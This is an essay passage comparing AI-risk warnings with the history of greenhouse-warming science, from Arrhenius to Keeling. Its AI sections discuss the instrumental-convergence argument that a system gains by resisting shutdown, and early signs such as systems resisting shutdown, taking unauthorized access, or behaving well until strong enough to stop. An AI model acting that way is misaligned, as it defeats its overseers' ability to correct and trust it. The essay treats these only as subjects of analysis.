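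Landau-Taylor agrees with more of this than his tone suggests. He writes that technology's power to destroy grows, and that the world is surely closer to a technological apocalypse than it was in 1918. He adds that we cannot work out from this whether to fear one in five years or in five hundred. The two men therefore disagree mainly about how fast the risk is rising, which neither the list of failed alarms nor the story of the doctor can measure.

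### Alarms that came true for the people who raised them

A different reply is that many of the mocked warnings were correct. The blog essay *The doomers were right* points out that machines did put textile workers out of work, coffee houses did breed revolution, and books did make people worse at reciting epic poems from memory. It says the same of warnings about television, the internet and complex reading, though that claim is more open to dispute.

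The two sides can judge the case of the textile workers differently. The fear that automation would destroy jobs goes back to the Luddites of the early nineteenth century. CSIS considers it the best example of a fear that leads to bad policy, because it kept proving wrong. Over the long run people did find other work, but many of the weavers lost their trade, as they had feared.

The essay's reply relies on selected examples, as the sceptics' argument does. A sceptic could also accept all of the essay's examples and still say that the predicted catastrophes did not happen, because later generations got used to most of these changes or even welcomed them. The reply is most useful for judging warnings about AI's effects on jobs and skills. It is much less useful for judging warnings of extinction, because no later generation would exist to get used to it.

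*Contra Scott Alexander on AI Safety Arguments*, by the podcasters Collins and Collins, defends the sceptics by looking for what separated accurate doomsday predictions from inaccurate ones. This is a better method than listing failures, because it has to explain the successes too. Among other things, the piece stresses that legitimate concerns come with solutions people can act on. Having a solution is relevant to where to spend money first, but it is a poor test of whether a danger exists, since an asteroid heading for Earth would be just as real if nobody knew how to deflect it.

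## The case for judging a warning by the kind of theory behind it

Some writers think a forecast should be judged by what it rests on, not by the success of climate predictions or the failure of other warnings. If it rests on something that will still hold in fifty years, people should take it seriously however many other warnings have failed. Arrhenius's success gives no support to a forecast that only extends a past trend.

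Vaden Masrani (2021), in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, makes this case against AI forecasts. His target is longtermism, the view that the most important effects of what we do now lie in the far future, which has led many of its supporters to work on AI risk. He starts from the philosopher Karl Popper's 1957 argument that nobody can predict the course of human history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can predict what people will discover. Anyone who could describe a discovery today would already have made it. Masrani illustrates this last point with a story from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, in which someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is, and the forecaster invents it by explaining it.

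The story shows that nobody can fully describe an invention in advance. But people can sometimes see one coming, as Szilard did with nuclear weapons years before anyone knew how to build one. Someone who gives a warning also claims less than a prophet, only that something may well happen. Popper's argument also counts against reassurance. If nobody can foresee what people will discover, nobody can rule AGI out, even though Masrani calls "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" a completely nonsensical prediction.

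### Laws and trends

Max Daniel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already objected to an earlier essay of Masrani's because Popper's argument would also rule out climate policy. The effects of climate change in 2100 depend on batteries, nuclear fusion and relations between the US and China. Popper would call all of these unpredictable, yet few people conclude that governments should do nothing. Daniel thought climate change and AI safety "differ in degree but not in kind". Nobody has observed human-level AI or 6°C of warming, he wrote, but people have already seen milder versions of both problems. He accepted another commenter's statement that the climate discussion seemed "significantly more grounded".

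Masrani replied that climate forecasts differ in kind from AI forecasts, because they use laws while AI forecasts use trends. A law holds everywhere and always, so astronomers can say that Halley's Comet will return in 2061 because gravity will work the same way then, as will the greenhouse effect. But a trend can stop at any time. A child who is one foot tall at age one and two feet tall at two will not be fifty feet tall at fifty, and nothing guarantees that computer chips will keep improving at their old rate.

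The difference between a law and a trend is real, but a climate forecast needs both. In the formula for warming given earlier, ΔT = S × log₂(C / C₀), the logarithm and much of the climate sensitivity, S, come from physics. The future concentration, C, depends on how much fuel people burn, which no physical law determines. Arrhenius got this part wrong because he greatly underestimated how fast emissions would grow.

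Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared seventeen projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2001 with what happened afterwards. Ten matched the observed warming. To remove the error that comes from guessing emissions wrongly, they also compared the warming per unit of forcing, which is the extra energy trapped by added greenhouse gases and other human influences. Fourteen matched on that measure. Hansen's middle scenario from 1988 overestimated the warming by about 54 percent, largely because he had expected methane and some industrial gases to build up faster than they did, but its warming per unit of forcing matched observations.

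Most of the projections also overestimated CO2 concentrations, some by as much as 40 parts per million. At a sensitivity of 3°C, an extra 40 parts per million near today's concentration adds about 0.4°C of eventual warming. The physics had errors too. Several modellers in the 1970s ignored the heat that the deep ocean takes up, which made their models overestimate warming, and ignored every influence on the climate except CO2, which made them underestimate it. Their projections were about right partly because these errors happened to offset each other.

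So the laws held up better than the trends, as Masrani would expect. But anyone in 1988 who wanted to know how warm 2017 would be also had to guess a trend, and Daniel is right that this resembles guessing about AI. Climate modellers dealt with this by making their forecasts conditional. Hansen published three emissions scenarios and the warming he projected for each. Popper did not object to conditional predictions of this kind.

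Masrani accepts only modest climate predictions as lawful, namely that greenhouse gases warm the planet and that adding more will warm it further. He thinks detailed forecasts eighty or a hundred years ahead are close to meaningless, and he cites a 2008 survey in which only 19 percent of climate scientists thought models did a good job of projecting sea levels fifty years out. By his standard, Arrhenius's claim about temperature would have passed, but most claims about what the warming would do to people would have failed, and those are the claims that gave governments a reason to act.

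Much of the disagreement over AI timelines is about which growth curve to assume. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) explains that people who expect AI to transform society soon usually assume exponential growth, while many of their critics assume S-curves, which look similar at first but then flatten. Both assumptions have produced bad forecasts. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction and concluded that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a leading critic of exponential forecasts, fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 percent of people, though he offered the figure as notional. US internet use is now above 90 percent. Fisher and Severini conclude that science cannot prove either side right about the long run, so Masrani is fair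 to call AI timelines trends.

### Whether AI warnings contain anything like a law

People who warn about AI need not give a date, though. Like Hansen, they can make a conditional claim: if someone builds a very capable system with goals of its own, it will tend to seek power over people. The best candidate for a law supporting this claim is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some things, such as resources and staying switched on, are useful for almost any goal.

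A toy example shows why people find the thesis persuasive. Suppose a system can let its operators switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, it does better by staying on in three cases out of four. The argument uses no facts about engineering, so it should apply to any system that pursues goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues published more general theorems of this kind in 2021.

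But the figure of three in four depends on assuming that each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be a system's favourite. Companies train AI systems towards particular behaviour, so the goals of real systems are not random, and nobody can yet calculate from the training which goals will result. The true share could be close to zero or close to one. The figure also leaves out how hard a system would resist its operators and whether it would succeed.

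Philosophers who have examined the formal work are cautious about it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish the thesis in a form strong enough to support a warning of existential catastrophe. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in it but thinks it may be of limited use for prediction, because we can't always rank a system's options by power without knowing its goals. He adds that the thesis is more predictive for a system with a good chance of near-absolute power, which is the situation people fear most, but nobody has such a system to test.

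AI warnings therefore have something like a mechanism but no agreed quantity to match climate sensitivity.

### Probabilities without data or theory

People who warn about AI often give a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not use these figures. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic from past cases, as car insurers do, or from a reliable model of how the event would happen. Scientists who study asteroids do both. They estimate how often large impacts happen from thousands of small ones they have observed, and they use physics to work out how large an impact would ruin harvests worldwide. For extinction by AI there are no comparable past cases and no accepted theory, so forecasters have only their own judgement.

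Judgements of the risk from AI differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an excellent record on world events) put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters said practically zero. The participants had a financial incentive to persuade one another and spent months trying, but few changed their minds.

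Forecasters' past accuracy cannot settle who is right about extinction, because extinction is too unlike the events they have been scored on. Forecasts of rare events are also very hard to score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and a second one who is identical except that he never gives a probability below 1 percent. Under one common scoring rule, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to show that the second was worse.

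This is a strong argument that the numbers are unreliable, but it does not show that they are too high. Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to suspect that they are, such as that people who fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting it. They set aside reasons to suspect that the numbers are too low, because they think those who want to restrict freedom must justify their figures. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader of the essay replied that someone who thinks nobody can estimate the danger should not be confident that restrictions would increase it.

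Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the danger. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He mainly criticizes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as "fearmongering narratives". He thinks its editors set the bar for concern far too high and could not have had the expertise to be sure enough to dismiss the risk.

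Price draws his comparisons from institutions that already adjust their standards to how bad a mistake would be. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out to be well as possible heart attack cases, because missing a real one is worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price cites the space shuttle Challenger as a case where the standard was wrong. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, but its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster seals warned that cold could make them fail, and managers overruled them. Price also suggests using commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on the risk that people should accept from AI that could threaten the species.

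The aviation figure is hard to apply to AI because nobody has said what would count as one flight. The Challenger warning was also better grounded than the AI warnings are. The engineers knew which part would fail and why, and they could check the danger against the temperature forecast for the next morning. Price grants that their expertise was unusually clear, but he thinks they were in much the same position as people who worry about AI because they too lacked large statistical trials.

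Price also considers the objection that his rule would forbid almost anything if someone claimed a big enough disaster. He answers that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny, but Narayanan and Kapoor call those numbers guesses. His better reply is that officials often have to work with rough probabilities drawn from expert opinion, because doing nothing is also a choice.

Price disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor less than it seems. Price asks people to take the risk seriously, which requires less evidence than the burdensome restrictions that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose. They favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

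### Four tests

Someone who judges a warning by its theory will look for a stated mechanism, a quantity, a result that would refute the warning, and an early sign to watch for. Greenhouse warming and loss of control over AI compare as follows:

| Test | Greenhouse warming | Loss of control over AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Added CO2 makes it harder for heat to escape to space | Power helps a system to achieve almost any goal |
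| Quantity | Degrees of warming per doubling of CO2 | None that experts accept |
| Refuting result | A large rise in CO2 with no lasting rise in temperature | Very capable systems that leave power alone even when it would help them |
| Early sign | Warming near the ground while the stratosphere cools | Systems that resist shutdown or take access that nobody gave them |

These tests measure how well people can check a warning, so neither passing nor failing them settles whether it is true. *The Limits to Growth* used a computer model and gave quantities, but Masrani treats it as a clear case of mistaking trends for laws. However, it forecast that limits would become evident by 2072 if growth continued unchanged, so nobody can call it wrong yet.

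Researchers may remain unable to make the kind of baseline forecast for AI that climate scientists make. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that climate scientists can forecast what will happen if nobody tries to cut emissions, because cutting them is separate from ordinary business. AI companies make their systems more controllable as part of making a product people will buy, so it is hard to define a future without precautions as a baseline.

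Agreeing on what result would refute the warning is even harder, because some people who warn about AI expect a dangerous system to behave well until it is strong enough that it no longer has to. If they are right, good behaviour today is weak evidence of safety. But then they need to name some other finding that would change their minds, such as tests showing that systems behave the same way whether or not they appear to know they are being watched.

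Early signs are the most practical of the four. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters can usefully predict milestones, such as scores on tests of particular skills or effects on the job market, because these come often enough for others to check who was right. People who warn about AI could do the same with attempts by AI systems to avoid shutdown, but they would have to say in advance what each one would mean. Otherwise people will interpret the same event in opposite ways, as Cotra and Hattiangadi did with the break-in at Hugging Face.

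## Why scientists dismissed greenhouse warming from 1900 to the 1950s

Greenhouse warming already met two of the four tests in 1896, because Arrhenius had a mechanism and had calculated how many degrees a doubling of CO2 would add. Within a few years, however, most scientists who followed the subject believed that others had refuted him, and so did the next generation. These scientists had several objections, some of them good, which failed at different times and for different reasons, though people who tell this story as a lesson about ignored warnings often assume the scientists should have known better.

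### What Arrhenius calculated

Arrhenius wanted to explain the ice ages. The Stockholm Physics Society, which he had founded, argued about them often in the early 1890s. One member, the geologist Arvid Högbom, lectured on how CO2 moves between volcanoes, rocks, air and sea, and thought the air might once have held several times as much CO2 as it does now, or much less. Arrhenius set out to calculate whether changes of that size could bring on an ice age.

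Water vapour absorbs more infrared than CO2 does, but it stays in the air for only days, and the amount the air can hold depends on the temperature. The level of CO2 changes slowly, and in Arrhenius's theory volcanoes set it. If CO2 rises, the air warms a little and holds more vapour, which warms it further, so the level of CO2 regulates the amount of water vapour.

Arrhenius needed to know how much infrared CO2 and water vapour each absorb in the amounts found in the atmosphere. The proper method was a laboratory experiment, but in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature* he admitted that nobody had done it and that he could not afford the apparatus. Instead, he used the American astronomer Samuel Langley's measurements of infrared from the full moon, taken with the moon at different heights in the sky and in different seasons. Rays from a low moon pass through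 more air, and so more CO2, and on humid nights they pass through more water vapour. By comparing the readings, Arrhenius could estimate the effect of each gas separately. The readings were so irregular that he had to average them in groups. Where his calculations implied that a gas strengthened a ray passing through it, he set the absorption to zero.

Arrhenius then calculated the temperature change in each season for every block of 10 degrees of latitude by 20 of longitude, first for CO2 alone and then with the extra water vapour. *Arrhenius' 1896 Model of the Greenhouse Effect in Context* (Crawford, 1997) cites estimates that this took between 10,000 and 100,000 calculations. He found that multiplying the CO2 by a given factor always adds about the same warming, as in the formula given earlier. A 50% increase in CO2 added about 3°C, and a doubling added 5 to 6°C.

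Arrhenius's figure for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide was too high by most later estimates. Weart, in *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming*, calls the calculations "almost worthless", because the data on absorption were poor and Arrhenius could make only crude guesses about effects such as clouds. Weart thinks Arrhenius had, at best, shown that the warming might be large enough to matter.

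Arrhenius did not warn anyone about warming. His 1896 paper does not state outright that burning coal will warm the planet, though his later work does. Högbom had noticed that industry was adding CO2 about as fast as natural processes did, but a year's coal burning raised the level by barely a thousandth, and he expected the sea to absorb five-sixths of any extra gas. According to Weart's essay *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (American Institute of Physics, 2026), Arrhenius thought CO2 would take perhaps three thousand years to double at the 1896 rate of burning.

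By 1908 people were burning so much more coal that Arrhenius now spoke of warming within centuries. In a popular book that year, quoted in Distillations' *Future Calculations*, he looked forward to "more equable and better climates" and bigger harvests. Another eminent scientist, Walter Nernst, daydreamed about setting fire to useless coal seams to warm the Earth. So the scientists who rejected Arrhenius's idea after 1900 were rejecting a theory of the ice ages that came with a pleasant remark about the distant future, not ignoring a warning.

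### The tube experiment

The most famous objection came in 1900 from another Swede, the physicist Knut Ångström. His paper *Ueber die Bedeutung des Wasserdampfes und der Kohlensäure bei der Absorption* reported an experiment by his assistant, J. Koch, who shone infrared from a source at 100°C through a 30-centimetre tube of CO2. The gas absorbed about 10 percent of the radiation. When Koch cut the pressure by a third, leaving a third less gas in the tube, the absorption changed by at most 0.4 percent of the total radiation. Ångström concluded that CO2 was already absorbing nearly all the infrared it could, so adding more would change almost nothing, an argument known as the saturation objection. He wrote that changes in the amount of CO2 would hardly matter as long as the air kept at least a fifth of the CO2 it then had.

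Koch's number was slightly wrong. In *What Ångström didn't know*, posted on the website RealClimate under the name raypierre (2007), the climate physicist Raymond Pierrehumbert recalculated the experiment from modern data and found that the absorption should have changed by about 1 percent. Koch was too confident in his instruments, but Pierrehumbert doubts that the right figure would have changed Ångström's mind, since Ångström already regarded a change of nearly half a percent as insignificant.

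A worse fault was that Koch tested only a narrow range of CO2 amounts, using one short tube at two pressures. A tube holding as much CO2 as the whole column of air above it would have been about 2.5 metres long. Pierrehumbert thinks that if Koch and Ångström had compared tubes of 10 centimetres and 1 metre, they would probably have found the correct law even with the instruments of 1900.

The scientists who dismissed greenhouse warming did not see that saturation is only partial. CO2 absorbs strongly at wavelengths between about 13.5 and 17 microns, where the air already holds enough CO2 to absorb nearly all the radiation. It absorbs weakly on either side of that band, where adding more makes the air opaque at wavelengths that used to get through. The strength of absorption falls off roughly exponentially away from the centre, so each doubling of CO2 widens the opaque band by about the same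 amount. This is the main reason warming rises with the logarithm of CO2 concentration.

Ångström's most serious mistake was in his reasoning, and even a perfect measurement would not have corrected it. He treated the atmosphere as a single slab, like the gas in the tube, and asked how much infrared got through. But infrared from the ground passes upwards from layer to layer, and the planet's temperature depends on the high, cold level from which it finally escapes to space.

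To use round numbers, suppose that the escaping radiation comes from an average height of 5 kilometres, where the air is at −18°C, and that the air gets 6.5°C warmer with each kilometre down. The ground is then at 14.5°C. If added CO2 raises the average height of escape by 150 metres, the air there is about 1°C colder, so the planet warms until the new level reaches −18°C. If the air still warms by 6.5°C per kilometre on the way down, the ground ends up about 1°C warmer.

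This result holds even if no infrared from the ground can get through the lowest three kilometres of air, because adding CO2 above them would still raise the height from which infrared escapes to space. Pierrehumbert gives the example of Venus, where the air is saturated in the sense Ångström meant, yet adding CO2 would still warm the planet.

Small percentage changes in the Earth's energy balance also matter. *A Saturated Gassy Argument* (Weart and Pierrehumbert, 2007) puts the effect of doubled CO2 at 4 watts per square metre, less than 2 percent of the roughly 240 watts of sunlight the Earth absorbs per square metre. Radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so the planet has to warm by about 0.4 percent to restore the balance. It radiates to space at about 255 degrees above absolute zero, and 0.4 percent of that is about 1°C, the figure given earlier for a doubling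 without extra water vapour.

Ångström had seen part of this. He noted at the end of his paper that with less CO2, absorption would take a thicker layer of air to complete, and the heat would spread a little more through the atmosphere. He treated this as minor and did not ask how it would affect the temperature. In 1920 the American meteorologist W. J. Humphreys also granted that doubling CO2 would change where in the air the absorption took place, but denied that it would appreciably change the total.

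But his criticism of Arrhenius's data was fair. Moonlight is so weak that Langley had to use a wide slit, which blurred neighbouring wavelengths. Arrhenius had therefore found CO2 absorbing across most of the infrared, whereas direct measurements showed only three bands. This was a good reason to distrust the figure of 5 to 6°C, but not to conclude that CO2 would cause no warming.

Many readers still treated the warming effect as zero. In *Knut Angstrom on Atmospheric Absorption* (1901), published in the US journal Monthly Weather Review, Very and Abbe told geologists who had adopted Arrhenius's theory that it "evidently fails". The American geologist T. C. Chamberlin, who had supported the theory, decided that it was wrong. Arrhenius replied in a long paper in 1901, where he attacked Koch's measurement and explained that absorption in the upper layers was what counted. According to the essay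 for AIP, other scientists seem not to have noticed the paper or not to have understood it.

### The overlap with water vapour

Scientists of the time found another objection more persuasive. Water vapour is far more abundant than CO2, and the two gases absorbed at the same wavelengths in the spectra they could record. If water vapour already blocked those wavelengths, adding CO2 would make no difference.

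The objection that water vapour masks the effect of CO2 lasted for half a century. In 1941 a US Weather Bureau publication called this masking a "fatal blow" to the CO2 theory. In 1951 the climatologist C. E. P. Brooks wrote in the American Meteorological Society's *Compendium of Meteorology* that scientists had abandoned the theory once they found that vapour absorbed all the radiation CO2 would. But the evidence had been thin from the start. Ångström wrote in 1900 that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet measured how much infrared radiation different depths of vapour absorb from a cool source. Very and Abbe noticed the same gap in the note in which they declared Arrhenius's theory a failure.

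The objection was wrong in two ways. First, early instruments blurred many narrow lines into broad bands, but most of the important CO2 lines do not coincide with vapour lines. In the thin upper air each line becomes narrower still, leaving gaps through which radiation can escape unless CO2 blocks it. Second, vapour becomes scarce with height while CO2 stays evenly mixed, so the air from which most infrared escapes contains very little vapour. Weart and Pierrehumbert point out that scientists knew the upper air was dry but considered only the total amount of vapour overhead.

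E. O. Hulburt, a physicist at the US Naval Research Laboratory, came close to the answer in 1931, when he calculated that doubling or halving CO2 would change the surface temperature by about 4°C. He complained that other physicists were interested in the fine structure of the absorption bands, because of quantum mechanics, "and not in getting accurate absorption coefficients". He published in the *Physical Review*, which few meteorologists read, and hardly anyone noticed.

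In the 1940s the American military paid for better measurements of how infrared passes through high, thin air, because its bombers flew there and infrared might help them find an enemy. In 1952 the physicist Lewis Kaplan used the new data to show that adding CO2 to the upper atmosphere must change the balance of radiation. In 1956 Gilbert Plass, who did infrared research for weapons, used one of the new digital computers to calculate the radiation layer by layer through the atmosphere, and estimated that doubling CO2 would warm the Earth by 3 to 4°C.

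Other scientists did not accept Plass's figure, with good reason, because he had left out changes in water vapour and clouds. One authority thought it "almost certain" that the numbers would need strong revision. But Plass had shown that nobody could rule out warming by pointing to the spectrum. He also wrote that if temperatures kept rising to the end of the century, this would firmly establish that CO2 could change the climate.

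### Callendar's case in 1938

By then the English steam engineer Guy Callendar had been defending the theory for almost twenty years. In 1938 he told the Royal Meteorological Society in London that the world had been warming, that CO2 had risen by about 10 percent since the nineteenth century, and that the added CO2 could explain the warming. He estimated that doubling CO2 would raise temperatures by 2°C, which implies that the 10 percent rise would eventually produce about 0.3°C. He also answered the saturation objection, arguing that even if the CO2 in the air already absorbed all the infrared passing through, more of it would raise the height at which the crucial absorption took place.

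Most meteorologists gave Callendar little credit. They rightly distrusted his CO2 figures, which he had compiled from old measurements by many different people. Nineteenth-century observers had found that the CO2 level rose near a flock of sheep and fell in London on a bank holiday. One critic immediately pointed out that Callendar had calculated only the heat that radiation carries upwards and ignored the large amount carried by rising warm air. Others said that a warmer world would have more clouds, which would reflect sunlight and limit the warming. Callendar admitted that nobody could calculate the effect of clouds.

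In his essay for AIP, Weart judges that the scientists who dismissed Callendar "were reasoning well enough". They thought the warming up to 1940 was mainly natural, and later work found that it was, since CO2 had not yet risen enough to cause it. The physics of the time was also not good enough to show whether more CO2 would make much difference.

Callendar was wrong about what he most wanted to prove, that CO2 had already warmed the world. Weart calls this a fortunate mistake because it brought the theory back to other scientists' attention. The case is uncomfortable for people who want warnings rewarded for being right, because someone who accepted Callendar's argument in 1938 would have reached a true conclusion about CO2 partly from a false claim about the recent past. When Northern Hemisphere temperatures fell for some decades after the 1940s, several leading climatologists took the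 cooling as a reason to doubt the whole theory.

Like Arrhenius, Callendar was not alarmed. He thought a self-sustaining warmer climate might follow in some later century, and he did not mind the idea.

### The ocean objection

Even scientists who accepted Callendar's physics could doubt that CO2 would build up in the air. Seawater holds about fifty times as much carbon as the air. If new CO2 divided between sea and air in that proportion, only about 2 percent would stay in the air. In 1924 Alfred Lotka called the sea "a vast equalizer" that would take up 95 percent. Others expected plants to grow faster and absorb some of the gas. As late as 1955 the ocean expert Kurt Buch called uptake by the sea the main objection to Callendar's claims.

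Callendar replied that only a thin surface layer of the sea touches the air. He argued that this layer would quickly fill with CO2, and that the water below would take thousands of years to reach the surface. He was right about the layer, but nobody knew how fast the ocean turned over. A 1957 review found that estimates of how long a CO2 molecule stays in the air before entering the sea ranged from 16 hours to about 1,000 years.

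Scientists could use radioactive carbon-14 to test whether the sea was absorbing the CO2 from burning coal and oil. Carbon-14 forms high in the atmosphere and decays over thousands of years, so coal and oil, which are far older, contain none. Burning them dilutes the carbon-14 in the air. In 1955 the chemist Hans Suess compared old and new wood and found this dilution, but it was so slight that he concluded the sea was absorbing most of the new CO2. His data were poor, and about ten years later he reported a much greater dilution.

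Suess then worked with Roger Revelle, director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. In 1957 they reported that a typical CO2 molecule stays in the air for about ten years before it dissolves in the sea, and that the oceans take several hundred years to turn over. Both findings seemed reassuring, and Revelle and Suess wrote that the sea must have absorbed most of the CO2 from fuel.

Revelle, though, had studied seawater chemistry for years and saw a further problem. Most of the carbon in the sea exists as ions, mainly bicarbonate, and only a little as dissolved gas. Adding CO2 makes the water more acidic, which turns more of the carbon back into gas that can escape to the air. Revelle calculated that when the CO2 pressure rises by 10 percent, the total carbon in the water rises by only about 1 percent. The surface layer can therefore hold only about a tenth as much extra CO2 as a simple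 calculation would give. The average CO2 molecule in the air does enter the sea within ten years, but another soon comes out to replace it.

The same factor of ten explains Högbom's estimate. The sea holds fifty times as much carbon as the air but takes up extra carbon only a tenth as readily, so it eventually absorbs about five-sixths of what is added to the air. Crawford credits Högbom with pointing to this buffering in the 1890s. Högbom and Arrhenius had the final balance about right, but it takes thousands of years to reach, and they did not realise how far the sea would lag behind if people burned fuel faster.

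According to Weart, Revelle added the paragraph about buffering as an afterthought, on a slip taped to his own copy of the draft. The paragraph almost contradicts the rest of the paper, and most readers missed its importance. In 1958 Callendar still could not understand why the oceans were not absorbing more carbon dioxide. In 1959 the Swedish meteorologists Bert Bolin and Erik Eriksson explained clearly that most of the added gas would return to the air before slow currents could carry it down.

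The objection was partly right. The sea and the land have together absorbed a little over half of the CO2 that people have emitted. But the level in the air keeps rising when only about half is absorbed, whereas absorbing Lotka's 95 percent would have nearly stopped the rise.

### Whether CO2 was rising

The doubts about Callendar's old measurements were reasonable, but scientists then concluded that nobody could do much better. In the mid-1950s a Scandinavian group set up fifteen stations, and their readings differed by up to a factor of two. A leading authority thought it "almost hopeless" to get reliable estimates that way. Two scientists wrote in 1956 that finding a trend might take many decades of measurements. The Scandinavians' own methods had caused much of the variation, but nobody realised this until much later.

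Charles David Keeling, a young geochemist whom Revelle hired, suspected that he could remove the noise from carbon dioxide measurements. He bought a more accurate and much more expensive infrared instrument than others thought necessary, and he measured in Antarctica and near the top of Mauna Loa in Hawaii, far from factories and forests. Revelle had planned only a single set of measurements for someone to repeat in twenty years. In 1960, with two years of Antarctic data, Keeling reported that the carbon dioxide level was already rising, at about the rate expected if the sea were not taking up most of the emissions.

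Keeling was a little lucky, because an unusual natural release of CO2, related to an El Niño (a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific), had exaggerated the rise in those two years. But measurements at Mauna Loa continued, and the level was higher every year.

### How soon it would matter

Several scientists who accepted the physics saw no urgency because they expected the warming to take centuries. Their forecasts, as Weart reports them for AIP, depended mostly on their assumptions about fuel.

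| Scientist and date | Assumption about fuel | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhenius, 1896 | Burning stays at the 1896 rate | CO2 doubles in perhaps 3,000 years |
| Arrhenius, 1908 | Burning has grown since 1896 | Warming within a few centuries |
| Lotka, 1924 | The sea absorbs nothing | CO2 doubles in 500 years |
| Plass, 1956 | Burning stays at the 1950s rate | 1.1°C of warming per century |
| Revelle, 1957 | Burning stays constant | CO2 levels off after a few centuries, at most 40 percent higher |
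| Bolin and Eriksson, 1959 | Burning grows exponentially | CO2 rises about 25 percent by 2000 |

Assuming that fuel use stays constant makes the doubling of CO2 look much further away than it does if fuel use grows. Suppose that the first year's fuel adds a thousandth to the CO2 in the air and that none of it leaves. If fuel use stays constant, the level doubles in 1,000 years. If it grows by 3 percent a year, the level doubles in about 116 years. Lotka's estimate left out the sea, which should have made doubling look alarmingly close, yet it still put doubling five centuries away.

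Even without a precise forecast of fuel use, these scientists could have seen that constant burning was a poor guess. Arrhenius had seen consumption rise so much in twelve years that he changed his own estimate from millennia to centuries. Revelle added that the warming might become significant within decades if burning kept growing exponentially, but he used the constant rate for his main calculation. Scientists on both sides of the argument about CO2 assumed a constant rate, which was the weakest of the assumptions behind the lack of concern about warming.

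### Which dismissals were reasonable

| Objection | On the evidence of the day | What answered it |
|---|---|---|
| CO2 already absorbs all it can | Unsound, since the tube could not represent the upper air | Arrhenius in 1901, then Kaplan and Plass |
| Water vapour blocks the same wavelengths | Untested, because the instruments blurred the lines | Sharper spectra in the 1940s |
| The sea will absorb the gas | Plausible but untested | Revelle and Suess in 1957, Bolin and Eriksson in 1959 |
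| Nobody has shown that CO2 is rising | Sound | Keeling in 1960 |
| CO2 did not cause the warming of the 1930s | Sound, and mainly right | Nothing |
| The estimates of warming are unreliable | Sound | Better models, though clouds remained uncertain |
| The warming is centuries away | Untested, and doubtful even then | Forecasts that allowed for growth |

The sound objections were all about what Arrhenius and Callendar had failed to prove. Critics were right that the data were poor and that clouds might change the answer, though they could not be sure in which direction. The mistaken objections went further and ruled the effect out. The 1941 Weather Bureau publication concluded that "no probable increase" in CO2 could materially affect the radiation balance. A reader at the time could have checked the evidence for that claim and found an experiment with a short tube, some blurred spectra and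 very little about water vapour.

Weart says that the critics reasoned well enough about Callendar, but he also remarks on "how thin the arguments were" against CO2 warming in general. Both judgements fit the record, because the evidence on both sides was thin, which justified doubt but not certainty. In 1938, Callendar and anyone who wanted to refute him had to rely on absorption data from 1905 and 1911.

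A careful reader could also have checked whether the critics had answered the replies to their objections. Arrhenius had explained the importance of the upper layers of the atmosphere in 1901, Hulburt had published his calculation in 1931, and Callendar had described the thin surface layer of the sea by 1940. Nobody seems to have shown that any of them was wrong. The lack of a rebuttal would not have proved them right, since scientists leave many bad papers unanswered too, but it would have shown the reader that the question was still open when textbooks treated it as closed.

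The case against greenhouse warming looked stronger than it was because it combined several objections that shared the same mistake. The saturation, water vapour and ocean objections each treated something layered as uniform: the air in the tube experiment, the total vapour overhead, and the whole volume of the sea. All three had to be wrong for CO2 to matter. If a scientist thought each was 80 percent likely to be right, and mistakenly treated them as independent, the chance that all three were wrong would seem to be less than 1 percent. But a scientist who saw the mistake in one objection had reason to look for it in the others, and Callendar had pointed out the layers in both the air and the sea.

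The objections also fit what nearly everyone believed, that nature kept itself in balance and that people were too small to disturb it. Scientists who found a plausible reason for the climate to stay the same stopped looking for counterarguments, according to Global Warming Science's *The History of the Greenhouse Effect*, which adapts Weart's work. Few people were studying the question anyway. Climatologists mostly compiled weather statistics for farmers and engineers, and Plass and Revelle both came to the question from other work.

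Some of the delay was avoidable. Weart and Pierrehumbert think that scientists could have understood the main points about absorption by the 1930s, or even the 1920s, if anyone had thought the subject worth the trouble. The ocean's uptake of CO2 and the rise of CO2 in the air were harder to establish, because that took carbon-14 measurements and instruments that nobody had before the 1940s and 1950s. A fair-minded scientist in 1935 could therefore have known that more CO2 would warm the planet by some uncertain amount, but not how much of it would stay in the air.

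## What was known by the Charney report of 1979

By 1960 the physics of absorption was sound enough to show that more CO2 would warm the planet, and Keeling had found that the level was rising, but nobody had detected any resulting warming. Over the next twenty years, while the Northern Hemisphere was cooling, scientists went from expecting an uncertain amount of warming to estimating a range in degrees.

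### A presidential panel looks ahead to 2000

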